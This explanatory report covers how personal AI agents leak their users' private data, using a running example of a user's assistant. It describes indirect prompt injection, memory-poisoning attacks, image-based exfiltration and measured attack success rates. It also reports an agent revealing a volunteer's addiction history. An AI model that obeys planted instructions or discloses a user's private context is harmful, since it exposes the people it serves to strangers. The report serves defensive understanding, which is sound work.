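# Private information held by personal AI agents: how attackers extract it, how it is protected and how protection is tested

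## What a personal AI agent is and how its data can be stolen

A personal AI agent is an AI assistant that serves one user over months, remembers earlier sessions and can act through tools, for example by sending mail or changing a calendar. OpenClaw, a well-known open-source agent released in November 2025, runs continuously on the user's own device or in the cloud, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and stores the user's preferences and past conversations long term. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 330,000 stars, a rough measure of interest, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

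Much of such an agent's usefulness comes from the personal information it has. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026), a study of attacks on OpenClaw, treats steadily accumulating personal data as a defining feature of personal agents. An agent's private context is everything about the user that it can read: stored memories, past conversations, files and connected accounts. Extraction, also called exfiltration, means getting private context out of the agent to someone the user did not choose. Because the agent already has access to this information, an outsider who gets text in front of it can sometimes make it send the information out, without breaking into anything.

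### A running example

Suppose that a user, Marta, has had the same assistant for a year. It can read and send her mail, edit her calendar, open her notes and browse the web, and it has a memory for facts from earlier sessions. Today she asks it to arrange a dinner next week with a colleague, Tomas, at a restaurant where she can eat. Six facts lie within the assistant's reach:

| Fact | Where the assistant finds it | Who may learn it |
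|---|---|---|
| Her free evenings next week | Calendar | Tomas, the restaurant |
| Her kidney disease | Mail from a clinic, memory | Her doctors |
| Her salary | Notes | Her bank, her employer's payroll office |
| A backup login code for her bank account | Notes | Nobody |
| A job interview at another company | Calendar | That company |
| Her home address | Memory | Friends, delivery services she orders from |

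*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) builds test cases for agents in much this way, by attaching to each sensitive fact the set of people who may know it and hiding that set from the agent. Marta's assistant is in the same position because she never wrote down the last column, so it has to work out from the circumstances who may know each fact. The task is also awkward because it depends on two of the six facts, and Tomas needs only one of them. He must learn which evenings are free, but he doesn't need to hear the diagnosis, which the assistant uses to pick a suitable restaurant.

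### One stream of text

The assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text it can take in at once is its context window. The model itself keeps nothing from Marta's earlier sessions. Her assistant's "memory", like that of most agents, is ordinary software that stores conversations and facts in files or databases, looks up whatever seems relevant to the current request and copies it into the context window.

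When Marta makes her request, this software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), some stored memories and her words into one long text. The model answers with a tool call, which is a structured request to a program with arguments the model fills in. In this case, it asks the calendar program for next week's entries. The software runs the program, adds the result to the end of the text and sends it all back to the model, which may then search the mailbox for Tomas's last message, look up restaurants and finally write to Tomas. An agent is a language model running in this loop. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, notes that the user never sees most of the intermediate steps, although private data passes through every one of them.

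By the end of the task, the context window contains Marta's request, Tomas's mail, restaurant pages written by strangers and perhaps a newsletter that the mailbox search happened to return. The model receives all of it in the same form, as text.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

If someone has put an instruction for the assistant in that newsletter, the model may follow it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) recalls coining the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database.

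The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the instructions in. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into content the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Here the main user is often the victim. The direct form matters little for a personal agent, because Marta has no reason to steal her own data. Everyone else is a third party, including Tomas when he replies to an email the assistant wrote.

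Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, work on the subject had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Using Microsoft's Bing Chat and applications they built on the GPT-4 model, they showed that someone with no access to a system could steer it by placing text where the system would later read it. They also named personal assistants that read mail, hold personal data and can send mail as a likely target for data theft. At the time, most such assistants had been announced but not released. Companies have since put them into wide use, and Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

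### Why the model confuses the sources

Developers label each part of the stream with role tags, which show whether it comes from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. Training teaches the model to obey the user and to treat tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these tags work. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which tag a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on that activity. When they then gave the model text that sounded like a user but was tagged as tool output, the classifier mostly classified it as user text.

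The model therefore internally treats text that sounds like the user almost the same as text labeled as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secrets, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose with this confusion, from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Prompt injection is hard to fix. Programmers ended most SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused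 deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. David C concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should limit the damage it can do.

Newer models seem somewhat better at resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's test scenarios for browser agents. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. These are large improvements on the models that Ye and colleagues studied, the newest of which belonged to OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

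But a model can resist an attack in two ways. It can recognise that a passage came from a web page and therefore carries no authority, or it can recognise a familiar kind of attack. Only the first protects against an attack nobody has tried before, and Ye and colleagues think that defences have mostly relied on the second. Either could produce a result of zero on a fixed set of scenarios. A rate of 2% is also not small when a stranger can send Marta as many emails as he likes for free. Products in use have also continued to leak data. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that attacks in August made xAI's Grok reveal users' chats and Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password.

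### Three conditions for theft

If the model may be fooled, safety depends on what a fooled model can do. Willison argued in June 2025 that theft of this kind needs three things together in one agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data off.

An attacker can steal data only if the agent holds private data, reads untrusted content through which the attacker can give the agent instructions, and has an outbound channel. An outbound channel is any way data can leave the agent, including sending a message, loading an image or opening a web address.

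Marta's assistant meets all three conditions through its mail connection alone. It can read the clinic's letters in her mailbox, anyone who knows her address can send it text, and it can send mail itself. Removing its web access would therefore not make it safe. Willison makes a similar point about a tool that connects agents to GitHub. That tool alone let an agent read private projects, read public comments by strangers, and publish.

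To support this argument, Willison lists seventeen reported cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in June 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel. The model could still be fooled, but attackers could no longer get the data out. No vendor can do this for a user who connects tools from several vendors, since each controls only its own part. Willison therefore advises such users to avoid the combination altogether, which is difficult when the assistant's purpose is to read and answer mail.

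The results for Opus 5 weaken Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" trick any agent with all three features, but his claim that theft by injection requires all three has held up better. That second claim covers only theft, and an agent can also give away private data without an attacker. Staab and colleagues ran an OpenClaw agent through 39 sequences of office and household tasks and counted 87 privacy failures in 240 steps. In 67 of those failures, the agent completed its task, so the user would have had little reason to look closer. In one case, it told a food bank coordinator about a volunteer's history of addiction recovery.

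### Proper and improper flows of the same fact

Secrecy is a poor standard for judging whether that was a failure. Some people already knew the volunteer's history, and Marta's assistant must share some personal facts to be useful. Most research on agents and privacy uses contextual integrity, a standard from the philosopher Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this standard, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. Five elements describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as confidentiality or consent. *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum, 2007) calls this condition the transmission principle.

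When Marta's assistant books a check-up and tells her clinic that she has kidney disease, the flow is proper because the clinic needs the diagnosis and must keep it confidential. If the assistant explains its choice of restaurant by writing the same diagnosis into the calendar invitation for a dinner, the sender, subject and fact are unchanged, but the flow is improper because the recipient is a colleague, Tomas, who has no duty of confidentiality. The diagnosis may also reach other people, because every invitee can read the event's description, including those from outside the organisation. *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes a reminder of this in one of its test prompts for agents.

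*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) gives the rule that changing even one element creates a different flow that needs a new judgment. The assistant can therefore compromise by asking the restaurant for a low-salt meal, which changes the type of information and leaves out the diagnosis. The rule also means that no fact is simply safe or unsafe to share with a given person. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a patient who properly tells a doctor about a physical condition but has no reason to mention a salary.

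One objection is that the theory depends on existing practice and so treats every new practice as suspect. Nissenbaum partly agrees. She treats a breach of norms as a warning that calls for investigation, which may end in approval of the new practice. The theory is also harder to apply in new settings, which have few settled norms. Web search was the example in 2007, and assistants that write to other people in their user's name are arguably in the same position now. People can therefore reasonably disagree about what Marta's assistant may tell Tomas, though not about whether it may send her bank code to a stranger.

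### Who the attacker is

The typical attacker has no special access. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) calls someone "untrusted-but-admitted" when their text reaches the agent through a route the owner switched on, even though the owner doesn't trust them. Three kinds of attacker matter for Marta.

A stranger can send the user an email or publish a web page that the assistant may open while looking for restaurants. This attacker usually can't see the assistant's work and receives only what the assistant sends through an outbound channel. Sometimes the attacker's text is also stored in the assistant's memory and affects later sessions. This is called memory poisoning.

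A conversation partner exchanges messages with the assistant. This might be Tomas, another member of a group chat, or somebody who has taken over Tomas's account. They can use each answer to ask a better question. They may not need to inject any instructions, since a friendly question about why Thursday is impossible could be enough to get the assistant to reveal the job interview.

The third is a tool supplier, such as the maker of a restaurant-booking add-on. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) treats suppliers as a separate class of attacker, partly because agents draw on public collections of add-ons that anyone can contribute to. *ToolGuardian* (2026) considers a harmless-looking tool whose code also does something else, and a pair of tools in which one reads private files and the other provides an outbound connection. A supplier has an advantage over the stranger because its tool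 directly receives whatever the model writes into the arguments of a tool call. Carelessness is also a problem. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the network company Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent add-ons had at least one vulnerability.

### Other ways to lose the same data

Marta could lose the same six facts through a database breach or through extraction, and the two need different defences. In a breach, an intruder gets into the storage of her mail provider or of the company behind the assistant, often taking many users' data at once. In extraction, the storage works as designed and the assistant has valid permission to read the clinic's letter, so passwords and encryption don't stop it.

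Language models memorise some of their training text, and attackers can recover pieces of it by questioning the model. NIST lists this as a separate attack. Marta's assistant reads her bank code from her notes when it needs it, so the code need not have been in any training set. Cleaning the training data, or making the model forget parts of it, would not make the code any safer.

Malware, finally, is hostile software running on the victim's device. Studies of attacks on agents usually exclude it by assuming that the operating system is secure and that the attacker cannot access the device. The malicious add-on is harder to exclude, because Marta would have installed it herself and it may be able to read her files without going through the model. She therefore needs the usual precautions for installing software as well as any protection built around the model.

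## Listing what the agent knows about its user

Marta's assistant can read more than six pieces of text about her. Her diagnosis is in the clinic's letter, in the assistant's memory and probably in old chats where she asked for recipes, so deleting one copy leaves the others. Protecting her requires checking, for every store the assistant can read, who writes to it, when its contents enter the context window, and whether Marta can see and delete them.

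### Saved memories and summaries

Saved memories are short notes about the user, separate from the conversations they came from. Marta can create one by telling the assistant to remember something. ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenClaw also write them without being asked.

Anthropic and Google differ on what may go into these notes. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes by topic during a chat and by default leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects. A user can switch those on, but Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats whenever its Memory feature is on. Claude's restriction applies only to memory, so a chat in which Marta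 discussed her kidneys stays in her history, and Claude can find it there by searching.

ChatGPT now condenses many chats into one continually updated summary, while its older design kept a list of separate entries. The user can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. If Marta finds nothing about her kidneys there, ChatGPT may still have the information. Copilot also draws inferences from past chats. Microsoft stores these inferences and saved memories in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, which an organisation's administrators can search.

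### Past conversations and memory files

The full text of old conversations usually enters the context window only when the assistant looks something up. Claude shows this search on screen as a tool call. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when doing so is likely to improve an answer, and may list its sources below the answer, though the list can be incomplete. Old conversations also contain any information the assistant reported from other sources. If Marta once asked for a summary of the clinic's letter, that summary stays in the chat after she disconnects her mailbox.

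OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files that the user can open and edit. Its *Memory overview* describes a user profile and a file of lasting facts, both of which load at the start of a session. Notes from today and yesterday load when the user starts afresh, and the agent must search for older ones. The agent writes much of this itself. Before the agent condenses a long conversation to save space, the model saves anything important in a step the user doesn't see. A background process called dreaming then moves some notes into the file of lasting facts, chosen partly by how often searches have retrieved them. A remark Marta made once can therefore end up in the context window of every later session.

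### Connected accounts and stored logins

Connected email accounts and drives are often an agent's largest store of information about its user, and other people write much of what is in them. Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can draw on a user's Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Maps, search history and YouTube history. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from one of these sources to delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app it came from. Disconnecting the app leaves the fact in the chats, and if the user deletes only the chats, Gemini may find it in the app again.

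Stored logins also belong on the list because each one gives access to another store of data. When Gemini carries out tasks on the web, it uses a remote browser that keeps cookies, small files that keep the user signed in to websites. Marta can delete the cookies in the settings, which signs her out of every site in that browser. Wang and colleagues count API keys, which are passwords for programs, among the data that a vulnerable add-on could expose on a device running OpenClaw.

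A browser can use a cookie without the model reading it. The bank code in Marta's notes lacks this protection because any search that returns the note puts the code into the context window as text.

### What each product lets the user see and delete

| Product and maker | What it writes unasked | When this loads | What the user can inspect | What remains after a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, OpenAI | Saved memories, a running summary | When likely to improve an answer | Saved memories, chats, an incomplete summary | Deleting a chat leaves memories saved from it |
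| Claude, Anthropic | Notes by topic | In new conversations | Every note, all saved chats | Deleting a chat leaves its notes |
| Gemini, Google | Insights from past chats | When personalising an answer | A memory summary, chats | Deleting a chat leaves the fact in connected apps |
| Copilot, Microsoft | Saved memories, inferences from chats | When answering later chats | Saved memories, chats | Deleting a chat leaves saved memories |
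| OpenClaw | Profile, lasting facts, daily notes | Profile and lasting facts every session, older notes on search | All memory files | Forgetting a session leaves its transcript |

Users are most likely to make mistakes about the last column. Under Claude's previous design, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from memory within a day. Anthropic announced the current design on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). This design shows users each note separately, but deleting a chat no longer deletes the notes made from it.

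If a company sets its Copilot chats to be deleted after three months, Copilot still keeps the memories it made from them. Switching off personalisation from chat history deletes Copilot's inferences about the user, but Microsoft warns that they return if the user switches it back on within 30 days.

OpenClaw has a command for removing memories that came from particular sessions. It relies on records of which session produced each memory, so it misses notes without one. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* lists what else the command can leave behind, including the original transcripts, paraphrases, backups and copies held by other agents. It also states that a search that finds nothing more to delete "is not a certificate that no related information remains."

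### What ChatGPT stored about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had actually stored about its users, rather than what documentation describes. The researchers recruited regular users through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Eighty participants obtained their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, the EU data protection law that gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and donated them to the study. ChatGPT writes memories by calling an internal tool, and those calls appear in the exported data, so the researchers could match each memory to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 of the participants.

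Only 84 of these memories, or 4%, followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers found requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". They may have missed some, because the phrases they list are in English and 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages. Even if there were twice as many requests, ChatGPT would have created more than 90% of the memories without being asked.

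The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the contents. It found personal data as defined by the GDPR in 28% of memories, and data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health and religion, in 7%. Of the participants, 91% had personal data in memory, 54% had data from a protected category and 35% had something about their health. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked. Users asked for only about 4% of all memories, so ChatGPT probably stored a good part of the sensitive 7% without being asked.

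These labels are rough. On a sample of 100 memories, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time on average. The 28% figure is probably also too low legally, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and nearly every memory in an account contains information about its owner.

GPT-4o found psychological information in 52% of memories, though this information was not always intimate. Of those memories, 73% recorded desires, a category that covers ordinary preferences as well as life goals, and 14% recorded emotions.

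The researchers also report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. This figure is based on shared wording. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the conversation or in earlier memories, but only 47% appeared in the message that triggered it. A memory can share the user's wording without being true. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana and was recorded as liking Nirvana. In a separate check of meaning, GPT-4o rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o had no access to.

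The researchers built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT would remember from a message and suggests a rewording that leaves the user out. A message saying that the user needs to quit cannabis becomes a general question about how people quit. They tested two versions on about 36 messages, one trained on examples and one given examples only in its prompt. GPT-4o judged the rewording more private in 94.4% of cases for the trained version and 100% for the prompted one. Human annotators found that the answers stayed useful in 87% and 91% of cases, respectively.

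That result is promising, but the test was easy. The judge only had to pick which of two messages revealed less about the user, so a reworded message could win and still reveal a lot. Several general questions about quitting cannabis, for example, would still suggest who needs the answer. Rewording also doesn't protect facts the assistant gets from mail or a calendar.

The percentages don't carry over to users in general. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, nearly three quarters were men, two thirds were under 35 and almost all lived in the United States or Europe. They had also agreed to give strangers their private chats, which people with more to hide are presumably less willing to do. The counts describe separate saved entries, which OpenAI has since supplemented with the running summary. The study does show that finding out what sensitive data an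 agent holds requires inspecting its store, not just reading the maker's policy.

### Why a year of facts is worse than a day of them

Suppose the assistant's memory says that Marta avoids salt, her calendar shows a hospital visit every three months, and in an old chat she asked about sick pay. Together these facts come close to revealing her diagnosis, though none does so alone. The assistant can combine them, so an attacker wouldn't need to steal all three and work it out. Google presents connecting information across apps as a main benefit of Personal Intelligence.

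The chats contain more about the user than the memories drawn from them. Dash and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT's memory and tested them on about 13,600 messages. ChatGPT had saved nothing from most of these messages. Between 32% and 35% of the memories the models produced had sensitive content, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's own. The researchers had first removed messages without sensitive data, which may explain part of the difference. Deleting the saved memories would therefore leave much of the profile in place if the chats stayed searchable.

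The assistant also keeps facts after they stop being useful. A record of Marta's interview is useful for perhaps a week, but a year later it still shows that she tried to leave her job. OpenClaw recommends writing profile facts as current instructions without dates, and replacing them when they change. This keeps the profile short and consistent, but readers can't tell when a fact was last true. For notes about permissions and temporary limits, OpenClaw recommends recording an expiry condition and, where it matters, the source. Ordinary personal facts would benefit from the same treatment, because under contextual integrity, who should receive a fact depends on the setting it came from. That setting is lost if the assistant reduces a letter from a clinic to a memory that reads "has kidney disease".

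### An inventory for Marta

Her inventory needs a row for each copy because each is loaded in its own way and has to be deleted separately. This inventory assumes that her assistant loads its memory in every session and searches everything else.

| Fact | Store | When loaded | Sensitivity | Proper recipients | Deletion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free evenings next week | Calendar | On search | Low | Tomas, the restaurant | After next week |
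| Kidney disease | Clinic's mail | On search | High | Her doctors | Keep, but move out of the assistant's reach |
| Kidney disease | Memory | Every session | High | Her doctors | Today |
| Needs low-salt meals | Memory, replacing the diagnosis | Every session | Medium | Restaurants she books | Review in a year |
| Salary | Notes | On search | High | Her bank, payroll office | Today, if no task needs it |
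| Backup login code | Notes | On search | Very high | Nobody | Today, after moving it to a password manager |
| Job interview | Calendar | On search | High | That company | A week after the company decides |
| Home address | Memory | Every session | Medium | Friends, delivery services she orders from | When she moves |
| Login to a restaurant site | Browser cookies | Browser uses it on each visit | High | That site | After the booking |

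Marta can start quickly by asking the assistant what it knows about her, and Google suggests a prompt of this kind for Gemini. Its answer won't complete the list, because the model can answer only from what the software has loaded or found. She also has to open the memory settings, search her old chats and look through each connected account. Any old chat that repeats a sensitive fact should get its own row.

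### How much to keep

The argument for keeping more is that forgetting can also harm the user. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy that Claude can take into account when planning meals. Marta's diagnosis could matter more, because some common painkillers are risky for people with kidney disease, and an assistant that knows only about low-salt meals might suggest one. She can mention the diagnosis when she asks a medical question, but she has to remember to, and doing so in an ordinary chat creates a new copy of it.

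Keeping chats for less time leaves less for a later attacker to extract. By default, Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months, and users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Three months would suit most of Marta's chats, since the instructions she has asked Gemini to save remain until she deletes them. Turning activity off altogether would be much more disruptive because Gemini would lose access to Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Google would still keep new chats for up to 72 hours. Chats that human reviewers have already seen aren't deleted with the rest, and Google keeps them for up to three years. For a single sensitive question, a temporary chat is a better choice. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all offer a kind that creates no memories.

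Selective loading stores a fact but puts it into the context window only when a task needs it. This helps prevent careless disclosure, because the model can't mention a diagnosis it hasn't read. It helps much less against prompt injection, because an injected instruction can make the model search for the fact. A boundary that the search can't cross gives stronger protection. Claude's projects are separate workspaces, each with its own memory, and a search inside one covers only that project's chats. Marta could keep her medical questions in one project and her social plans outside it, but any chat connected to her mailbox could still read the clinic's letters.

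Users can also keep some material out of memory. In OpenClaw, they can exclude sessions triggered by incoming Gmail messages from the process that builds long-term memory. This doesn't remove what is already in memory, and an excluded session can still write to the memory files directly if its tools allow it.

Marta loses almost nothing by deleting the bank code and the salary today, and little by replacing the diagnosis with the diet it requires. Her address and diet are worth keeping in memory because she uses them often. A single retention period for everything would work poorly because it would delete the diet note on the same day as the salary. The mailbox and calendar are harder to deal with because she can't empty them without giving up the tasks she uses the assistant for.

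## Finding where outsiders' instructions enter and how they stay in memory

Marta's inventory shows what an attacker could take from her assistant. She also needs a list of the places where an outsider's text can reach the model. Most of that text matters only during a single task, but some enters the assistant's memory and can affect her long after she has deleted the email or closed the web page it came from.

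### Entry points to check

An entry point is any route by which someone else's text gets into the context window. Marta should check six of them.

| Entry point | Who can put text there | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Anyone who knows her address | Whether new mail can start a session without her, and whether that session can write to memory |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who can send her one | Whether her calendar automatically adds invitations from strangers |
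| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment or review | Whether the assistant can write to memory while it browses |
| Shared documents | Anyone who can edit the document or send her a file | Whether the assistant treats text inside images and PDFs as outside content |
| Links that pre-fill a request | Anyone who can get her to click | Whether the assistant acts before she has read the request |
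| Add-on skills | Their authors, and anyone who can change them later | Who wrote them, and when they load and update |

Marta's assistant can read a malicious email without her opening it. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish foreground work, which the user asks for in a chat, from background work, which a scheduler starts at set times. OpenClaw can check an inbox in the background and notify the user only when something meets a condition the user set, so a stranger's email can reach the model while Marta is asleep. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) also warns that an injection may need no input from the user.

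An attacker can make a link that pre-fills a request, so that the agent receives the attacker's words as though Marta had typed them. The role tag marks the words as hers, so training the model to distrust tool output doesn't help. Some attacks on Microsoft's Copilot began with such a link.

The last row should also cover settings files copied from the internet. People share ready-made instruction files for agents in public repositories (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, *Bad Memory*, 2026). A user who pastes one into an agent's workspace adopts every instruction in it.

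### Attempts seen in real use

Reports from 2026 show that people are putting instructions for AI systems on real websites, but not that anyone has stolen a user's private context this way.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known injection patterns. Many matches were false positives, because research papers and security blogs quote injections as examples. According to SecurityWeek, Google used Gemini and human reviewers to remove these. The remaining matches included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents off a site, attempts to improve a site's search ranking and some malicious instructions.

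Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that malicious prompt injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, attributes most of the injections it found to individual site authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking. Few of the injections tried to steal data. One tried to make assistants delete every file on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. The security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

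Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, is more alarmed. In *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), it described live pages designed to destroy data, make unauthorised payments or leak sensitive information, and counted 22 techniques for building such injections. In December 2025, it had found a page meant to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer. Unit 42 ranks these attacks by the attacker's aim because it has little information about which ones work. It knows of no confirmed success against an ad reviewer in use.

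*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) cites a 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender security team as evidence that outsiders can plant lasting recommendations in an assistant's memory under realistic conditions. This would bias the assistant's advice, which is a different harm from stealing private information.

These observations probably miss the attacks that matter most to Marta. A scan of public pages can't include her mail, invitations or shared documents, and Google left social media for a separate study. Searching for known patterns also misses false statements that contain no instruction. Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at AI assistants, so attackers are trying mail too. Nobody has published a count of successful thefts, so most evidence on success rates comes from experiments.

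### How one exposure becomes a lasting leak

Memory poisoning has two phases. In the first, the model reads an attacker's text during an ordinary task and saves some version of it. In the second, the software loads that entry in a later session and the model acts on it.

Suppose a restaurant's web page leads Marta's assistant to save a rule to invite a certain address to every event she creates. When the assistant sets up her dinner with Tomas on a later day, it also invites the attacker, who learns the time, the place and anything in the description. The attacker acted only once but can keep receiving data from new events until somebody removes the rule. The rule is also stored among Marta's real preferences, where there is less to mark it as suspicious than there was on a stranger's web page.

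In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated such an attack on ChatGPT's app for macOS. A web page that ChatGPT read for the user put an instruction into its memory. In every new chat after that, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers to the attacker's server by loading images from it. The attack worked because nothing checked the memory before ChatGPT saved it and because the app loaded images from untrusted servers. OpenAI closed the image route in September 2024, but web pages could still create memories at that point. OpenAI has since redesigned ChatGPT's memory.

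### Why HERMES was easier to poison than OpenClaw

In June 2026, Dash, Ge and colleagues (not the group that studied ChatGPT's memories) measured the two phases separately in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. They first identified four ways agents write to memory. An agent can save something because an outside text directly instructs it to, or because the developer's standing instructions are to save whatever seems useful. It can also save a summary of a long conversation, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, called a skill.

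They then built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases in which an agent meets an attacker's text during tasks involving mail, calendars, web pages and the like. They ran it on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an agent from Nous Research. The attack success rate is the share of cases that leave the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, in memory. The retrieval success rate is the share of those poisoned entries that affect the agent's behaviour in a later session. These rates appear in the table as "saved" and "used later".

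| Attack class | What the attacker's text does | OpenClaw: saved, used later | HERMES: saved, used later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Tells the agent to save something | 18.25%, 44.23% | 42.67%, 86.33% |
| Conditional command | Makes the saving depend on an ordinary reply from the user | 67.89%, 13.79% | 76.00%, 92.76% |
| Compaction poisoning | Repeats a claim so that a summary keeps it | 45.10%, 11.31% | 85.17%, 69.86% |
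| Plausible false fact | States something that seems worth saving | 8.33%, 5.93% | 64.50%, 42.12% |
| False precedent | Describes a past success that never happened | 31.67%, 11.72% | 73.33%, 35.45% |
| Skill insertion | Adds a harmful step to a task the agent saves as a skill | Not applicable | 58.33%, 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25%, 17.40% | 66.67%, 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging the products gives a complete-attack rate of about 43% on HERMES and 5% on OpenClaw.

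Dash, Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two agents write and load memory. HERMES's standing instructions make it save more, and it condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that an attacker's text can easily reach. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is always in the model's context. They say OpenClaw loads memory only when the agent searches for it.

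This explanation is only partly right for OpenClaw, whose core memory files load in every session, as Zhang and colleagues also found. The low rate of later use may therefore apply to entries stored elsewhere, such as in older daily notes, or to the version tested. An entry in a core file would be much more dangerous.

Even OpenClaw's 17.40% is for a single later session. If every relevant session carried that risk independently, the chance that at least one of ten would go wrong would be 1 − 0.826¹⁰, or about 85%. Real sessions aren't independent, because an entry that never loads stays harmless, but a low rate per session can still add up to a high risk for someone who uses an assistant daily. The study used only one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference between the two agents is more informative than either agent's exact rates.

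### Getting false memories into newer assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six newer models in May 2026. They made 700 pairs, each matching a document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory about the user. One language model wrote attack texts and another criticised the ones that failed, until the process produced a template that worked with many documents. When the assistant controlled its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of those meant to change how it used tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. Most rates were lower when a separate program decided what to save.

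In the second phase, the researchers placed false memories among ordinary ones and started new sessions. The software loaded the false memory 90% to 98% of the time when the new request concerned the same subject, and 3% to 18% of the time when it was unrelated. In related agent tasks, the agent acted on a loaded false memory 60% to 89% of the time. Over the whole sequence, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. The range was wide mainly because models differed in how readily they saved the memory. Memories meant to cause data theft were among the harder ones to plant.

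The researchers also took attacks that had worked in these tests and tried them on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, where 24 of 25 worked on each. This confirms that the problem exists in real products, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed overall, because the researchers chose ones that had already worked.

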